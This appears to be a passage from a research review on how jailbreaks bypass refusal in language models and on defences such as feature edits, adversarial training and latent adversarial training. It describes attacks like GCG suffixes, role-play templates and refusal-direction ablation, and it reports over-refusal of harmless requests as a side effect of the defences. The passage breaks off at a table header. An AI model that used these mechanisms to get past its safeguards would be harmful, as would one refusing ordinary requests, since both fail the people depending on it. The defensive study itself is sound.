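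LOCA restored refusal with an average of about 6 changes on Llama-3.1-8B, 9 on Gemma-3-27B, 10 on Qwen3-8B and 12 on Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma 3 it worked reliably only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods that also choose features by their estimated effect usually failed even with 20 changes. These methods average their estimates over all tokens and choose every feature at once. LOCA's performance also dropped when Kumar and Ahuja removed its token-by-token estimates and its recalculation.

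In these figures, "restored refusal" means only that the first token matched the first token of the original refusal. Kumar and Ahuja also used HarmBench's judge to evaluate complete answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again beat the other methods. But they ran that check after 20 changes, so it doesn't establish that six are enough to prevent a harmful answer.

The first-token measure fails when a jailbroken answer begins like a refusal. This happened with 10.0% of successful jailbreaks on Llama and 5.5% on Gemma 2. In one case the model wrote a refusal and then a second, compliant answer, much like the delayed jailbreaks in *JailbreakScope*. LOCA had almost nothing to correct in that case, because the first token already looked like the start of a refusal.

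LOCA provides fairly good evidence of necessity. Undoing the handful of changes it identifies is enough to stop the jailbreak from getting its usual opening, while undoing changes chosen by other methods mostly isn't. The paper doesn't test sufficiency, which would involve making the same few changes to the plain request, in the opposite direction, and seeing whether the model complies. It also doesn't test LOCA on harmless requests, since it offers the method as an explanation and not yet as a defence.

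A small set of changes may also explain less than it seems to. At each step on a long jailbreak, LOCA picks the best of tens of millions of options, because the Llama autoencoder has over 125,000 features and the prompt has hundreds of tokens. The changes it finds reverse the outcome efficiently, but they might not show how the jailbreak produced it. This worry is stronger because matching the tokens of the two prompts at random worked as well as matching them in order or by similarity. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry much the same safety information. If so, LOCA may be adding a general refusal signal wherever the model is most sensitive to it.

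In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's text. In the middle layers, it shifted towards chat-template tokens and punctuation. This fits the earlier evidence that a model gathers information about the request at the template tokens before it replies. The LOCA results cover many kinds of jailbreak, drawn from a collection made with 35 methods.

Kumar and Ahuja studied an AutoDAN prompt that told Llama it was in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal. One, made at the template token that opens the assistant's turn, strengthened a feature that is active after harmful requests. The other, made at a punctuation mark in the prompt, weakened a feature that is active on requests for computer code. The researchers concluded that the role play had both hidden the harm and made the request look like a programming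 task.

The case may also help explain why Wagle and colleagues' intervention failed. They removed only features that an attack had added. If a jailbreak also suppresses a feature that signals harm, removing the added features does not restore the suppressed one.

For the same prompt, LOCA's changes in layer 3 were much harder to interpret. It needed five, and the features it weakened respond to generic text, website newsletters and descriptions of chemical companies. The last change strengthened a feature that is usually active on harmless questions, and the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that feature. A researcher can therefore find a change that stops a jailbreak without understanding what the changed part does. A developer who made such a change permanent would have little idea what else it might affect.

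## Whether jailbreaks share one mechanism

A developer who repairs a weakness wants the repair to work against attacks other than those used to find the weakness, and to carry over to the next model. Different jailbreaks often have the same effect on a model's refusal signal, but there is much less evidence that they cause this effect in the same way. Even separate training runs on the same data can produce models that are vulnerable to noticeably different prompts.

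### A vector that carries over and probes that don't

Some of the best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026). They used a single class of jailbreaks to extract a "jailbreak vector", a direction in activation space that represents what a jailbreak adds to a request. This vector also weakened jailbreaks from other classes with very different content. They suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism, and they found that effective ones noticeably weaken the model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful. However, Zhao and colleagues found that this signal can stay high during suffix and template attacks, so its weakening doesn't explain every attack.

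Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers.

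The probes did well on new prompts from attacks in their training data. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the probes scored over 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The team then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. On these held-out attacks, average accuracy was usually below 70%, and in many cases the probes did worse than guessing. Linear probes averaged 41% on Qwen2.5-7B. They did best on Ministral-8B, at 79%, but that model had no explicit safety training.

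Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. However, a probe could fail on unfamiliar attacks even if all the attacks shared a mechanism. On Ministral-8B, the median attack worked on 26% of requests and the best on more than 90%, so a probe could score well by learning to recognise the style of the strongest attacks, which would not help with an unfamiliar one.

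The probe's cut-off could also lower its accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. Suppose a probe predicts success for any score above 0, and it scores an unfamiliar attack's failures at 1 and its successes at 3. The probe has ranked them perfectly, but it labels every attempt a success. A measure of ranking would have been more informative here than accuracy. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes cannot detect.

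The team also used the probes to change the models' activations. With no intervention, the models complied with an average of 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. Pushing activations towards what a non-linear probe associated with failed jailbreaks reduced this to 4.8%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 41.0%. Using a linear probe reduced compliance only to 15.2%. The features the probes found can therefore influence compliance. But the requests contained no jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a repair learned from one attack would stop another.

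### A shared effect without a shared cause

Two jailbreaks share an effect if they change the same internal quantity, such as the refusal signal, and a cause if they change it through the same components. Ball and colleagues' vector could work on many attacks only because the attacks share an effect, even if their causes differ.

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, and the first measures refusal. One jailbreak shifts the activations by (−2, 2) and another by (−2, −1). The cosine between these shifts is only 0.32, yet both lower refusal by 2. Subtracting the first shift from the second leaves (0, −3), so a vector taken from one jailbreak fully restores the refusal that the other removed. But a probe trained on the first jailbreak might learn to rely on a high value on the second coordinate, and would then miss the second jailbreak. The example is consistent with both studies,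 but it doesn't show which attention heads lowered refusal in either case.

In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found much the same pattern in real models. Eight jailbreak templates shifted activations in only weakly similar directions (the average pairwise cosine was about 0.3), but all eight lowered the component along the refusal direction. This shared decrease could account for all of the similarity. If the shifts were equally long and had nothing else in common, a cosine of 0.3 would mean that the refusal component made up 30% of each shift's squared length.

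Dang and Ngo also calculated a jailbreak direction by subtracting activations on plain harmful requests from activations on requests wrapped in templates. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.72 on Qwen2.5-7B, −0.82 on Gemma-2-9B and −0.30 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen and Gemma, the jailbreak direction is therefore mostly the reverse of the refusal direction, so subtracting it adds refusal, which should help against most jailbreaks. This explanation is weaker for Llama because its two directions are less opposed.

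These measurements come from the model's last layer, where a shared effect may mean very little. The vector there goes through a normalisation step, and then the model converts it directly into a score for each possible next token. Dang and Ngo prove that removing a direction u at this point is equivalent to changing the scores by a fixed pattern:

new scores ∝ old scores − s√d · cos(h, u) · f.

Removing the refusal direction raises some tokens' scores and lowers others, in proportions that depend only on that direction and the model's weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, it made "I" and "Sorry" less likely and "Sure" more likely. Jailbreaks that lower refusal at the layer tested may therefore have little in common beyond how the reply opens.

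A negative s amplifies refusal. Dang and Ngo tested this on four held-out templates, each with 100 harmful requests. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each model, the table shows the setting with the lowest attack success among those that turned less than 10% of the answers into repetitive text.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Safe requests refused before | Safe requests refused after |
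|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.8% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 0.5% | 7.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34.8% | 14.1% | 16.0% | 35.3% |

The average for Gemma combines four templates with very different results. At the stronger settings, three of them succeeded on 0 to 16% of requests, but a role-play template called Evil Confidant still succeeded on 54 to 69%. A 54% success rate on one template would contribute 13.5 of the remaining 14.1 points in the average.

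Evil Confidant may get past refusal by a different route, but this result doesn't show that it does. Amplification multiplies the existing refusal component. At s = −3, a component of 0.5 becomes 2, but a component of zero stays at zero, and a negative one moves further away from refusal. The template may have lowered the same component too far for amplification to restore it. Setting the component to a fixed value, as Yu and colleagues did in their restoration test, would avoid this problem. Dang and Ngo ran the amplification test with only one set of calibration prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

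To test for a shared cause, researchers would have to look earlier in the network. They could find the heads through which a suffix lowers refusal, restore only those heads during a role-play attack, and count how often the model refuses. The compromised heads that Yin and colleagues found don't show whether different attacks share a cause, because the team chose them from results pooled over several attacks.

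The distinction matters for defence because a shared effect lets developers counter many attacks in one place, but the model's responses to harmless requests depend on the same refusal signal. In Dang and Ngo's test, over-refusal more than doubled on all three models. A repair earlier in the network might do less damage, but it would cover only the attacks that pass through that part.

### The same training, run twice

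Comparing model families such as Llama and Gemma reveals little about why two models share a weakness, because the families differ in data, architecture and safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, removed most of these differences. They started with DataDecide, a public collection that includes models trained on 25 data recipes, each with its own sources and filtering. For each recipe, they took three base models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining seed, which sets the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each of these 75 models, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models.

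Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The team measured a model's vulnerability to each prompt as the share of its answers that were not refusals, then calculated how closely these results agreed between pairs of models.

With only 20 answers per prompt, chance would keep even two identical models from agreeing perfectly. The researchers therefore corrected each correlation r for the reliability of the two measurements:

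corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ show how well each model's results agree with themselves when the answers are split in half. In one group of models, copies of the same pretraining run had an uncorrected correlation of 0.930. With reliabilities of about 0.945, the corrected figure is 0.930 / 0.945, or 0.984.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation | Highly effective prompts that stay highly effective |
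|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The last column gives the share of prompts that got past refusal at least nine times in ten on one model and also did so on the other. By both measures, most of the drop in agreement between models comes from changing the pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The three correlations had the same order for all 25 data recipes. Data matters more for how often jailbreaks succeed on a model. The data recipe accounted for an estimated 49% of the variation in average vulnerability and the pretraining run for 32%, although both estimates are very uncertain.

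A new pretraining run also changes which attack looks most dangerous. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of their safety training, but in 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, a new pretraining run reversed their ranking about a quarter of the time, compared with 2.2% for reordering the safety training.

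Jailbreaks still transfer well between these models. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. But much of the agreement comes from templates that work well on every model and requests that every model often fails to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed these two effects from the results for a set of human-written jailbreaks, the average correlation between pretraining runs on the same data fell to about 0.42.

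The team also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. Tiny differences in how graphics processors calculate made the new models diverge. The average correlation among the three runs was 0.844, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to the figure for copies of a single run. A developer therefore can't reproduce a model's particular weaknesses by reusing its seed.

The main weakness in the evidence is the automated judge, which missed many refusals. Its estimate of average vulnerability was 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after a check against human labels. When two authors labelled 1,200 answers without knowing which model had written them, copies of the same run still agreed more closely than different runs did. The pattern also held with other safety data and in models with 150 and 300 million parameters.

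### One signal in different coordinates

Chang and colleagues then looked for the refusal direction in 12 of their models, which came from three pretraining runs on the same data. The directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 between models from the same run and −0.021 between models from different runs, so directions from different runs were almost at right angles.

This doesn't mean that the models refuse in different ways. The axes of a model's activation space are largely arbitrary, and one model may represent refusal as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1). To compare them, the team ran both models on the same instructions and calculated the rotation that best lined up their activations. They then rotated one model's refusal direction, removed it from the other model, and measured

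T = (vulnerability with borrowed direction − original vulnerability) / (vulnerability with own direction − original vulnerability).

T is 1 if the borrowed direction removes refusal as completely as the model's own direction. Rotation raised the average T for borrowed directions from 0.003 to 0.903, and 11 of the 12 models then met the standard the team had set in advance. A rotation calculated from mismatched prompts gave a T of only 0.043, so the result depends on matching the two models' activations correctly.

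The rotated direction may still not be the second model's own refusal direction. In three models, borrowed directions worked about as well as the model's own, even though their cosines with any of its candidate directions were only about 0.5. In three others, directions with cosines above 0.9 reached only 0.59 to 0.79. The fit also relied heavily on chat-template tokens, which every prompt shares. Chang and colleagues conclude only that a rotation can carry a working refusal direction from one run to another.

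They also tested whether the refusal signal explains why models from different pretraining runs are vulnerable to different prompts. They measured the signal at a late layer, as the distance each prompt's activation extended along the model's own refusal direction. When two models had the same data but different pretraining runs, the one with the stronger signal on a prompt tended to be less vulnerable to it, with a correlation of 0.575 after correcting for noise. Measurements inside two models can therefore partly predict which jailbreaks will work better on one than on the other.

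The team then changed the signal directly. For each prompt, they put both models' values on a common scale and moved one model's value along its own refusal direction to match the other's. In the first three pairs, this raised the correlation between the models' vulnerabilities from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90. Copies of one run correlate at about 0.98, and over all 12 tests the change closed about 49% of the gap to that level. Giving the same values to the wrong prompts made the models agree much less than before.

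About half of the difference between runs thus passes through one number per prompt. As with different attacks, the models seem to have a similar late refusal signal, but the same prompt lowers it by different amounts in different models. The experiment doesn't explain the other half of the difference. It also doesn't show why the signal responds differently, because it changes the signal only after earlier layers have produced it.

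Comparisons like these can exaggerate the difference between models if the direction is poorly measured. Dang and Ngo found that removing the standard refusal direction at the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B barely affected it, raising attack success from 6.7% to 10.3%. One might conclude that this model doesn't rely on such a direction. But last-layer activations all share a large common component, and the standard direction overlapped with it. They removed the overlap with

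u′ = u − (u · m)m,

where u is the standard direction and m is a unit vector along the average activation on harmless requests, and then rescaled u′ to length 1. Removing the corrected direction raised attack success to 56.7%. It also altered fewer harmless answers, 26% compared with 44%.

Models still differ in some ways after this correction. On Gemma-2-9B, the corrected removal raised attack success only to 14%. The model no longer opened with a refusal, but in 116 of 240 answers it then steered away from the request. Dang and Ngo could not find a direction that removed this second stage of refusal.

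### Reusing a repair on a new model

A repair is most likely to carry over when a developer repeats the safety training on the same base model. Copies of one pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses and closely aligned refusal directions. But the figure of 0.984 is probably optimistic for real updates, because Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the training examples between copies. A company that adds new safety data or changes its training method may alter the model much more.

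A developer can't copy an edit that protects a particular direction into a newly pretrained model, because the old direction has almost no effect there. This needn't be a serious obstacle, since calculating a new direction takes only a few hundred prompts. A list of attention heads may be harder to reuse, because training starts from random weights and head 14 of layer 21 may not have the same function in two different runs.

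Finding which prompts lower the refusal signal takes more work. Jailbreaks collected from the old model are still a useful starting point, but they will overrepresent that model's weaknesses and may miss new ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that each new pretraining run may need its own round of attacks. Comparing the refusal signal in the two models could help researchers choose which prompts to try first.

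Chang and colleagues compared directions and their values, not circuits, so two runs might have matching circuits that respond to prompts with different strengths, or quite different circuits that produce a similar signal. If the circuits match, a method for repairing one could work on both models once researchers had matched up the parts; otherwise, they would have to locate the weakness again in each model. The study also used fixed, readable jailbreaks, so its correlations don't show how well adversarial suffixes would transfer between runs, or how much an attacker would gain by searching for new ones on each model.

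## Adversarial training on prompts and on activations

A developer who repairs specific parts inside a model may have to find those parts again after every pretraining run. Adversarial training avoids this work. The developer attacks the current model, trains it to refuse under attack, and repeats. In the first successful version for chat models, the attacks changed only the prompt. In later versions, they perturb the model's activations, which brings the method closer to interpretability research, although the developer doesn't need to know what the activations mean.

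### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss L on pairs of an input x and a desired output y. Adversarial training lowers the loss under the worst disturbance δ from some allowed set Δ:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation changes the weights so that the attack fails. Suppose three disturbances give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0. Training reduces the third loss to, say, 0.3. The second disturbance now gives the highest loss, so the attack has to run again on the updated model.

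Methods for chat models usually change this in two ways. The attack looks for the δ that makes a particular harmful answer more likely, and the training loss has three parts:

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(ordinary answer | harmless prompt).

The first part pulls the model towards refusing, the second pushes it away from the harmful answer, and the third keeps it useful. Mazeika and colleagues included a term like the third in their method, because without one a model can learn to refuse everything. The second part also needs a limit. When the probability of the harmful answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its logarithm falls from −4.6 to −9.2, so training keeps rewarding a change that hardly matters. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) therefore set a cut-off in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, beyond which further improvement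 is barely rewarded.

For text, the inner search is the slowest step. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, and because tokens are discrete, the search can't move between them in small steps. GCG needs about 20 minutes on a high-end GPU to find one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, generating 64 new suffixes for a single training step would take more than 21 hours.

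### Disturbing the prompt

Plain refusal training teaches the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, without altering the harmful requests or the model's activations. It is a strong baseline against some attacks. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct extra training of this kind. The attack success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9% for GCG and from 48.8% to 13.5% for attacks that supply the start of the answer. But it rose from 8.9% to 14.3% for PAIR, which rewrites the request.

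R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, puts GCG suffixes into the training. To make this affordable, it keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them as training goes on:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the model as it now stands.
3. Update the weights with the three-part loss.
4. After every 50 updates, replace a fifth of the pool with fresh starting points, so that the suffixes stay varied.

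Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way. GCG succeeded on it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had been among the hardest open models to break. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR.

### Disturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens by attacking the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a vector δᵢ of limited length to the embedding of each prompt token. Because the embeddings can change continuously within that limit, the attack can follow the gradient directly. Ten steps were enough, whereas GCG runs the model thousands of times to find one suffix.

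The disturbed embeddings usually match no real token, so nobody could type the attacks used in training, and it was unclear whether the training would help against real prompts. In tests on five small models it did, although the PAIR attack still often succeeded on two of them. The disturbance was needed, since robustness did not improve when the team trained Gemma with a variant of the method but left the disturbance out.

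Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the embedding-attack loss could be used to estimate the GCG loss. Their p-value of 0.0075 matches what a correlation this strong would give with only four models. The link is plausible, but four models from one family are not enough to establish it.

### Disturbing the residual stream

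Latent adversarial training moves the disturbance deeper into the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into an early part f, which turns the input into activations, and a later part g, which turns those into an output. They then trained

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ],

where ε limits the size of the disturbance. If f is only the embedding step, this is adversarial training on embeddings.

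Casper and colleagues wanted to prepare a model for failures that its developers had not thought of, rather than to stop attackers who can edit activations. They argue that a network's later layers represent a text with fewer, more abstract features than the words themselves. A failure that is very hard to trigger by searching through prompts may therefore be easy to trigger by shifting a few features. Many of the shifted activations are states that no prompt could produce. Training on them can cover attacks nobody has found, but it may also train the model against dangers that do not exist.

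The researchers' evidence for latent training was stronger for images than for text. On an image classifier, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to new attacks by 68% more than training on altered images did. On a text classifier, its advantage over embedding training was 1.1%. In some configurations, both kinds of training made a language model more responsive to a trojan, a hidden trigger that the researchers planted in it.

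Casper and colleagues' attack only made the desired answer less likely, while Sheshadri and colleagues aimed theirs at a specific harmful answer. They disturbed four layers spread through the network, changing only the vectors at the prompt's tokens, and added this to embedding training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each of the six attacks they tried then succeeded less often than after plain refusal training, except where the rate was already zero and stayed there. PAIR's success rate fell to 3.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. The team reported no version with embedding training alone, so we can't tell from the Llama 3 comparison how much of the gain came from the deeper layers. They still found ways to jailbreak the trained model by hand.

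### What replaced these methods

The 2024 methods looked weaker in later tests. For *MixAT* (2025), researchers ran a range of attacks on 40 HarmBench requests and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. The attacks broke 82.5% of the requests on a Llama-3-8B model trained with CAT and 40% on Sheshadri and colleagues' published model. The researchers could not reproduce the published model's robustness when they retrained it with the public code, and the attacks broke 67.5% of the requests on the retrained version.

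MixAT starts from a persuasive paraphrase of the harmful request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. This reaches inputs that small perturbations of the plain request would not. Combining the two methods brought the figure down to 25%, compared with 37.5% when the model was trained on paraphrases and embedding perturbations separately.

The more robust MixAT model also refused many more harmless requests. Llama-3-8B without adversarial training answered 98% of XSTest's harmless requests, Sheshadri and colleagues' model answered 63.6%, and the MixAT model answered only 40%. It is hard to call this a better trade-off between robustness and over-refusal. The results on Zephyr-7B, another open chat model, are more convincing. There the MixAT model resisted more attacks than the CAT model and also answered more harmless requests, 74% compared with about 50%.

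*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some failures remain because the training prompts leave out whole ways of asking. Most research had worked on another cause of failure, in which the inner search misses the worst perturbation of a given prompt. The gaps in coverage may explain why a model that resists an elaborate suffix can still comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it.

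To widen the coverage, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it a harmful answer and had it write prompts that would naturally come before it. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were training. They then applied CAT's embedding disturbance to these prompts and called the combination distributional adversarial training (DAT). The table shows how often attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded across 100 harmful behaviours. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries many random variations of a prompt.

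| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding disturbance only (CAT) | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Each half of DAT stops the attacks that resemble it but not the others, which supports the idea of two separate sources of error. But the diffusion-written test prompts in the fourth column come from the same method that wrote DAT's training prompts. DAT is no better than CAT against GCG and Best-of-N, so its large lead in the last column comes almost entirely from an attack that it was trained against and its rivals were not. The main comparison includes no past-tense or translated requests, so it does not show that DAT fixes the failures that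 motivated it.

More varied prompts did help within this test. Going from one diffusion-written prompt per behaviour to 16 cut the success of such prompts from 54% to 22%, with little change in over-refusal. That over-refusal was already considerable, since compliance on XSTest fell from 66% before training to 46% after DAT. (The untrained model scores 98% in *MixAT*, so the two papers evidently count compliance differently.)

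*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) still uses latent training as a baseline, and other work tries to make it need less training or cause fewer side effects. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) replaces the disturbance found by search with a random one at selected layers, trains for only 20 steps, and then blends the new weights with the old ones to limit side effects. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies latent training to abstract personality traits instead of harmful requests, and claims similar robustness from a thousandth of the examples.

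### The case for training on behaviour

Behavioural adversarial training doesn't require a theory of how jailbreaks work. Researchers still disagree about how many refusal directions a model has and whether different attacks share a cause, but R2D2 runs the same way regardless. If GCG finds a route past refusal that nobody has described, training on the resulting suffix penalises that route too, whereas an internal repair covers only the routes that someone has identified.

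Adversarial training also acts directly on the model's answers, which are what developers care about. A direction or circuit is a proxy for harmful answers, and changing it as intended can leave the answers the same. When Wagle and colleagues removed the features an attack had added, the model still complied.

Developers can also repeat adversarial training on any checkpoint. As long as they make new attacks against the new weights, the training targets the new model's weaknesses, and no one has to match its attention heads or directions to those of the old model.

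The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the loss does not measure harm. R2D2 trains the model to produce one fixed refusal, and Xhonneux and colleagues used the same short apology for every harmful request. A model can lower such a loss by learning what the training requests look like, and R2D2's model seems to have done so. It refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also blunt commands, but when asked politely it would tell a story or answer a harmful request.

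Standard tests had missed this over-refusal. Researchers usually run MMLU and similar tests without the chat template, but run safety tests with it. A model can then refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well, because the tests leave out the template that triggers its refusals. Some of these tests also only compare the probabilities of several options, so the model never has to write an answer. Xhonneux and colleagues found CAT's over-refusal much milder than R2D2's when they used the template for both, but *MixAT* and Hu and colleagues later found a lot of over-refusal in CAT as well.

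Adversarial training has also sped up less than the success of embedding attacks suggests. Perturbations that are quick to compute leave weaknesses that only real attack prompts seem to fix, and these prompts are still slow to generate. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of MixAT's training examples improved its robustness but made training take several times as long.

Poor coverage is the hardest of these weaknesses to fix. In *MixAT*'s tests, GCG never broke the R2D2 model, but persuasive paraphrases worked on 65% of requests. Each newer method has added the kind of prompt that broke the last one. This is progress, but it requires developers to already know about an attack or have a generator that happens to produce something like it.

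### Between behaviour and mechanism

Latent adversarial training partly addresses this problem by changing the model's internal states directly, so it does not need a prompt that produces each state. But it does not explain what those states mean. It uses gradients to find a disturbance that produces the harmful answer, and that disturbance might lower the refusal signal, hide the harm in the request, or do something that nobody has named. Yu and colleagues make the training more mechanistic by replacing the search with a direction that researchers have already identified.

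Interpretability can also help latent training without explaining jailbreaks. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, worked with text classifiers and ranked every neuron in the MLPs by

score = Σ |activation × gradient of the loss|.

The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of neurons, searched for disturbances on the smaller model, and then trained the full model against them. This saved about a fifth of the computation in each step. The ranking identifies neurons that affect the loss, but it does not explain what they do. The researchers also found that correcting activations only at the last token of the last layer gave little protection. Correcting a single token is generally not enough, because the earlier tokens stay disturbed and attention in the next layer can carry their disturbance to the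 last token. Correcting a window of final tokens in early or middle layers worked much better. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' evidence that suffixes act through several template tokens, and it suggests where to intervene.

### What latent training does to refusal

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that latent training would remove the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, but they tested only behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared the internals of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat with those of two further-trained versions, one trained with disturbances to the embeddings and the other with disturbances to the fourth layer of the residual stream, following Casper and colleagues.

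For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, the team subtracted one instruction's activation vector from the other's. They then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for the most variation in these differences.

| Model | First direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Embedding training | 44% | 5% | 49% |
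| Latent training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Abbas and colleagues had expected the disturbances to spread refusal over many directions. They concluded that latent training instead concentrated refusal in fewer directions and made it easier to capture with a single vector. They are right about the concentration, but the single-vector claim is less well supported, because the first direction's share grew only slightly while the second's quadrupled. Refusal in the latent-trained model looks more two-dimensional than before.

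The team next calculated each model's difference-in-means refusal direction and removed it while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. The embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of them, the original 20.4% and the latent-trained model 16.9%. According to the paper, latent training made the model more vulnerable to this attack than either of the others. It clearly refused less often than the embedding-trained model, but its difference from the original (88 refusals compared with 106) may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap.

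The researchers also swapped the directions between models. The latent-trained model resisted the other two models' directions better than those models did, but its own direction was the most damaging for all three. The swap needs no rotation because all three models come from the same pretraining run, and Chang and colleagues found that such models have closely aligned refusal directions.

The latent-trained model's direction removes more refusal from the embedding-trained model than that model's own direction does, so the embedding-trained model's own direction was a poor estimate of what its refusals depend on. Its 38.1% in the first result is therefore partly a measurement error and overstates its robustness. Dang and Ngo had the same problem when a badly measured direction made Llama-3.2-3B appear to barely rely on one. Latent training may have made refusal easier to locate without making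 it much more fragile.

Casper and colleagues explicitly did not set out to defend against attacks that require access to the model's internals, as removing a direction does. Abbas and colleagues ran no prompt attacks and studied only one small model, with the untargeted form of latent training. Latent training could make a model easier to disable by editing but harder to jailbreak by prompting. To test this, researchers would have to run both kinds of attack on the same latent-trained models, using the most damaging direction they can find for each model.

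## Training and editing that target a located weakness

Yu and colleagues proposed refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which replaces the search for perturbations in latent adversarial training with removal of the refusal direction. Other methods adjust a few attention heads tied to one jailbreak, or make refusal harder to edit out of a published model. All of these methods depend on interpretability research having located the weakness correctly, so their results are a fairly direct test of whether locating a weakness helps anyone fix it.

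### Training without the refusal direction

ReFAT fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. It works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and recalculate the refusal direction at each layer. Fine-tuning keeps changing the model, so an old direction could go out of date.
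2. On about half of the steps, take the refusal direction out of the activations for the harmful requests. On Llama 3 this covers the last three quarters of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse these requests anyway.
4. Train it to answer the harmless requests, leaving their activations alone.

If x is a harmful request, h its activations and r the refusal direction, the loss is

L = −½ log p(refusal | x, h − r) − ½ log p(refusal | x, h) − log p(answer | harmless request).

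After training, the model runs with nothing removed. A model trained to refuse without its main refusal signal should still refuse when a jailbreak suppresses that signal.

The paper's formula for the removal subtracts the whole vector r, but its text describes deleting the component along r. In the earlier two-dimensional example, r was (2, 0) and one harmful request had activations of (2.8, 1.2). Subtracting r gives (0.8, 1.2), which is close to an ordinary harmless request. Deleting the component gives (0, 1.2), which overshoots. Subtraction seems to imitate a jailbreak better, but it is unclear which version the team ran.

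Yu and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then attacked the models with 400 other harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three automated judges. The last column gives the rate when the researchers removed the refusal direction themselves.

| Model | Added training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written templates | Direction removed |
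|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
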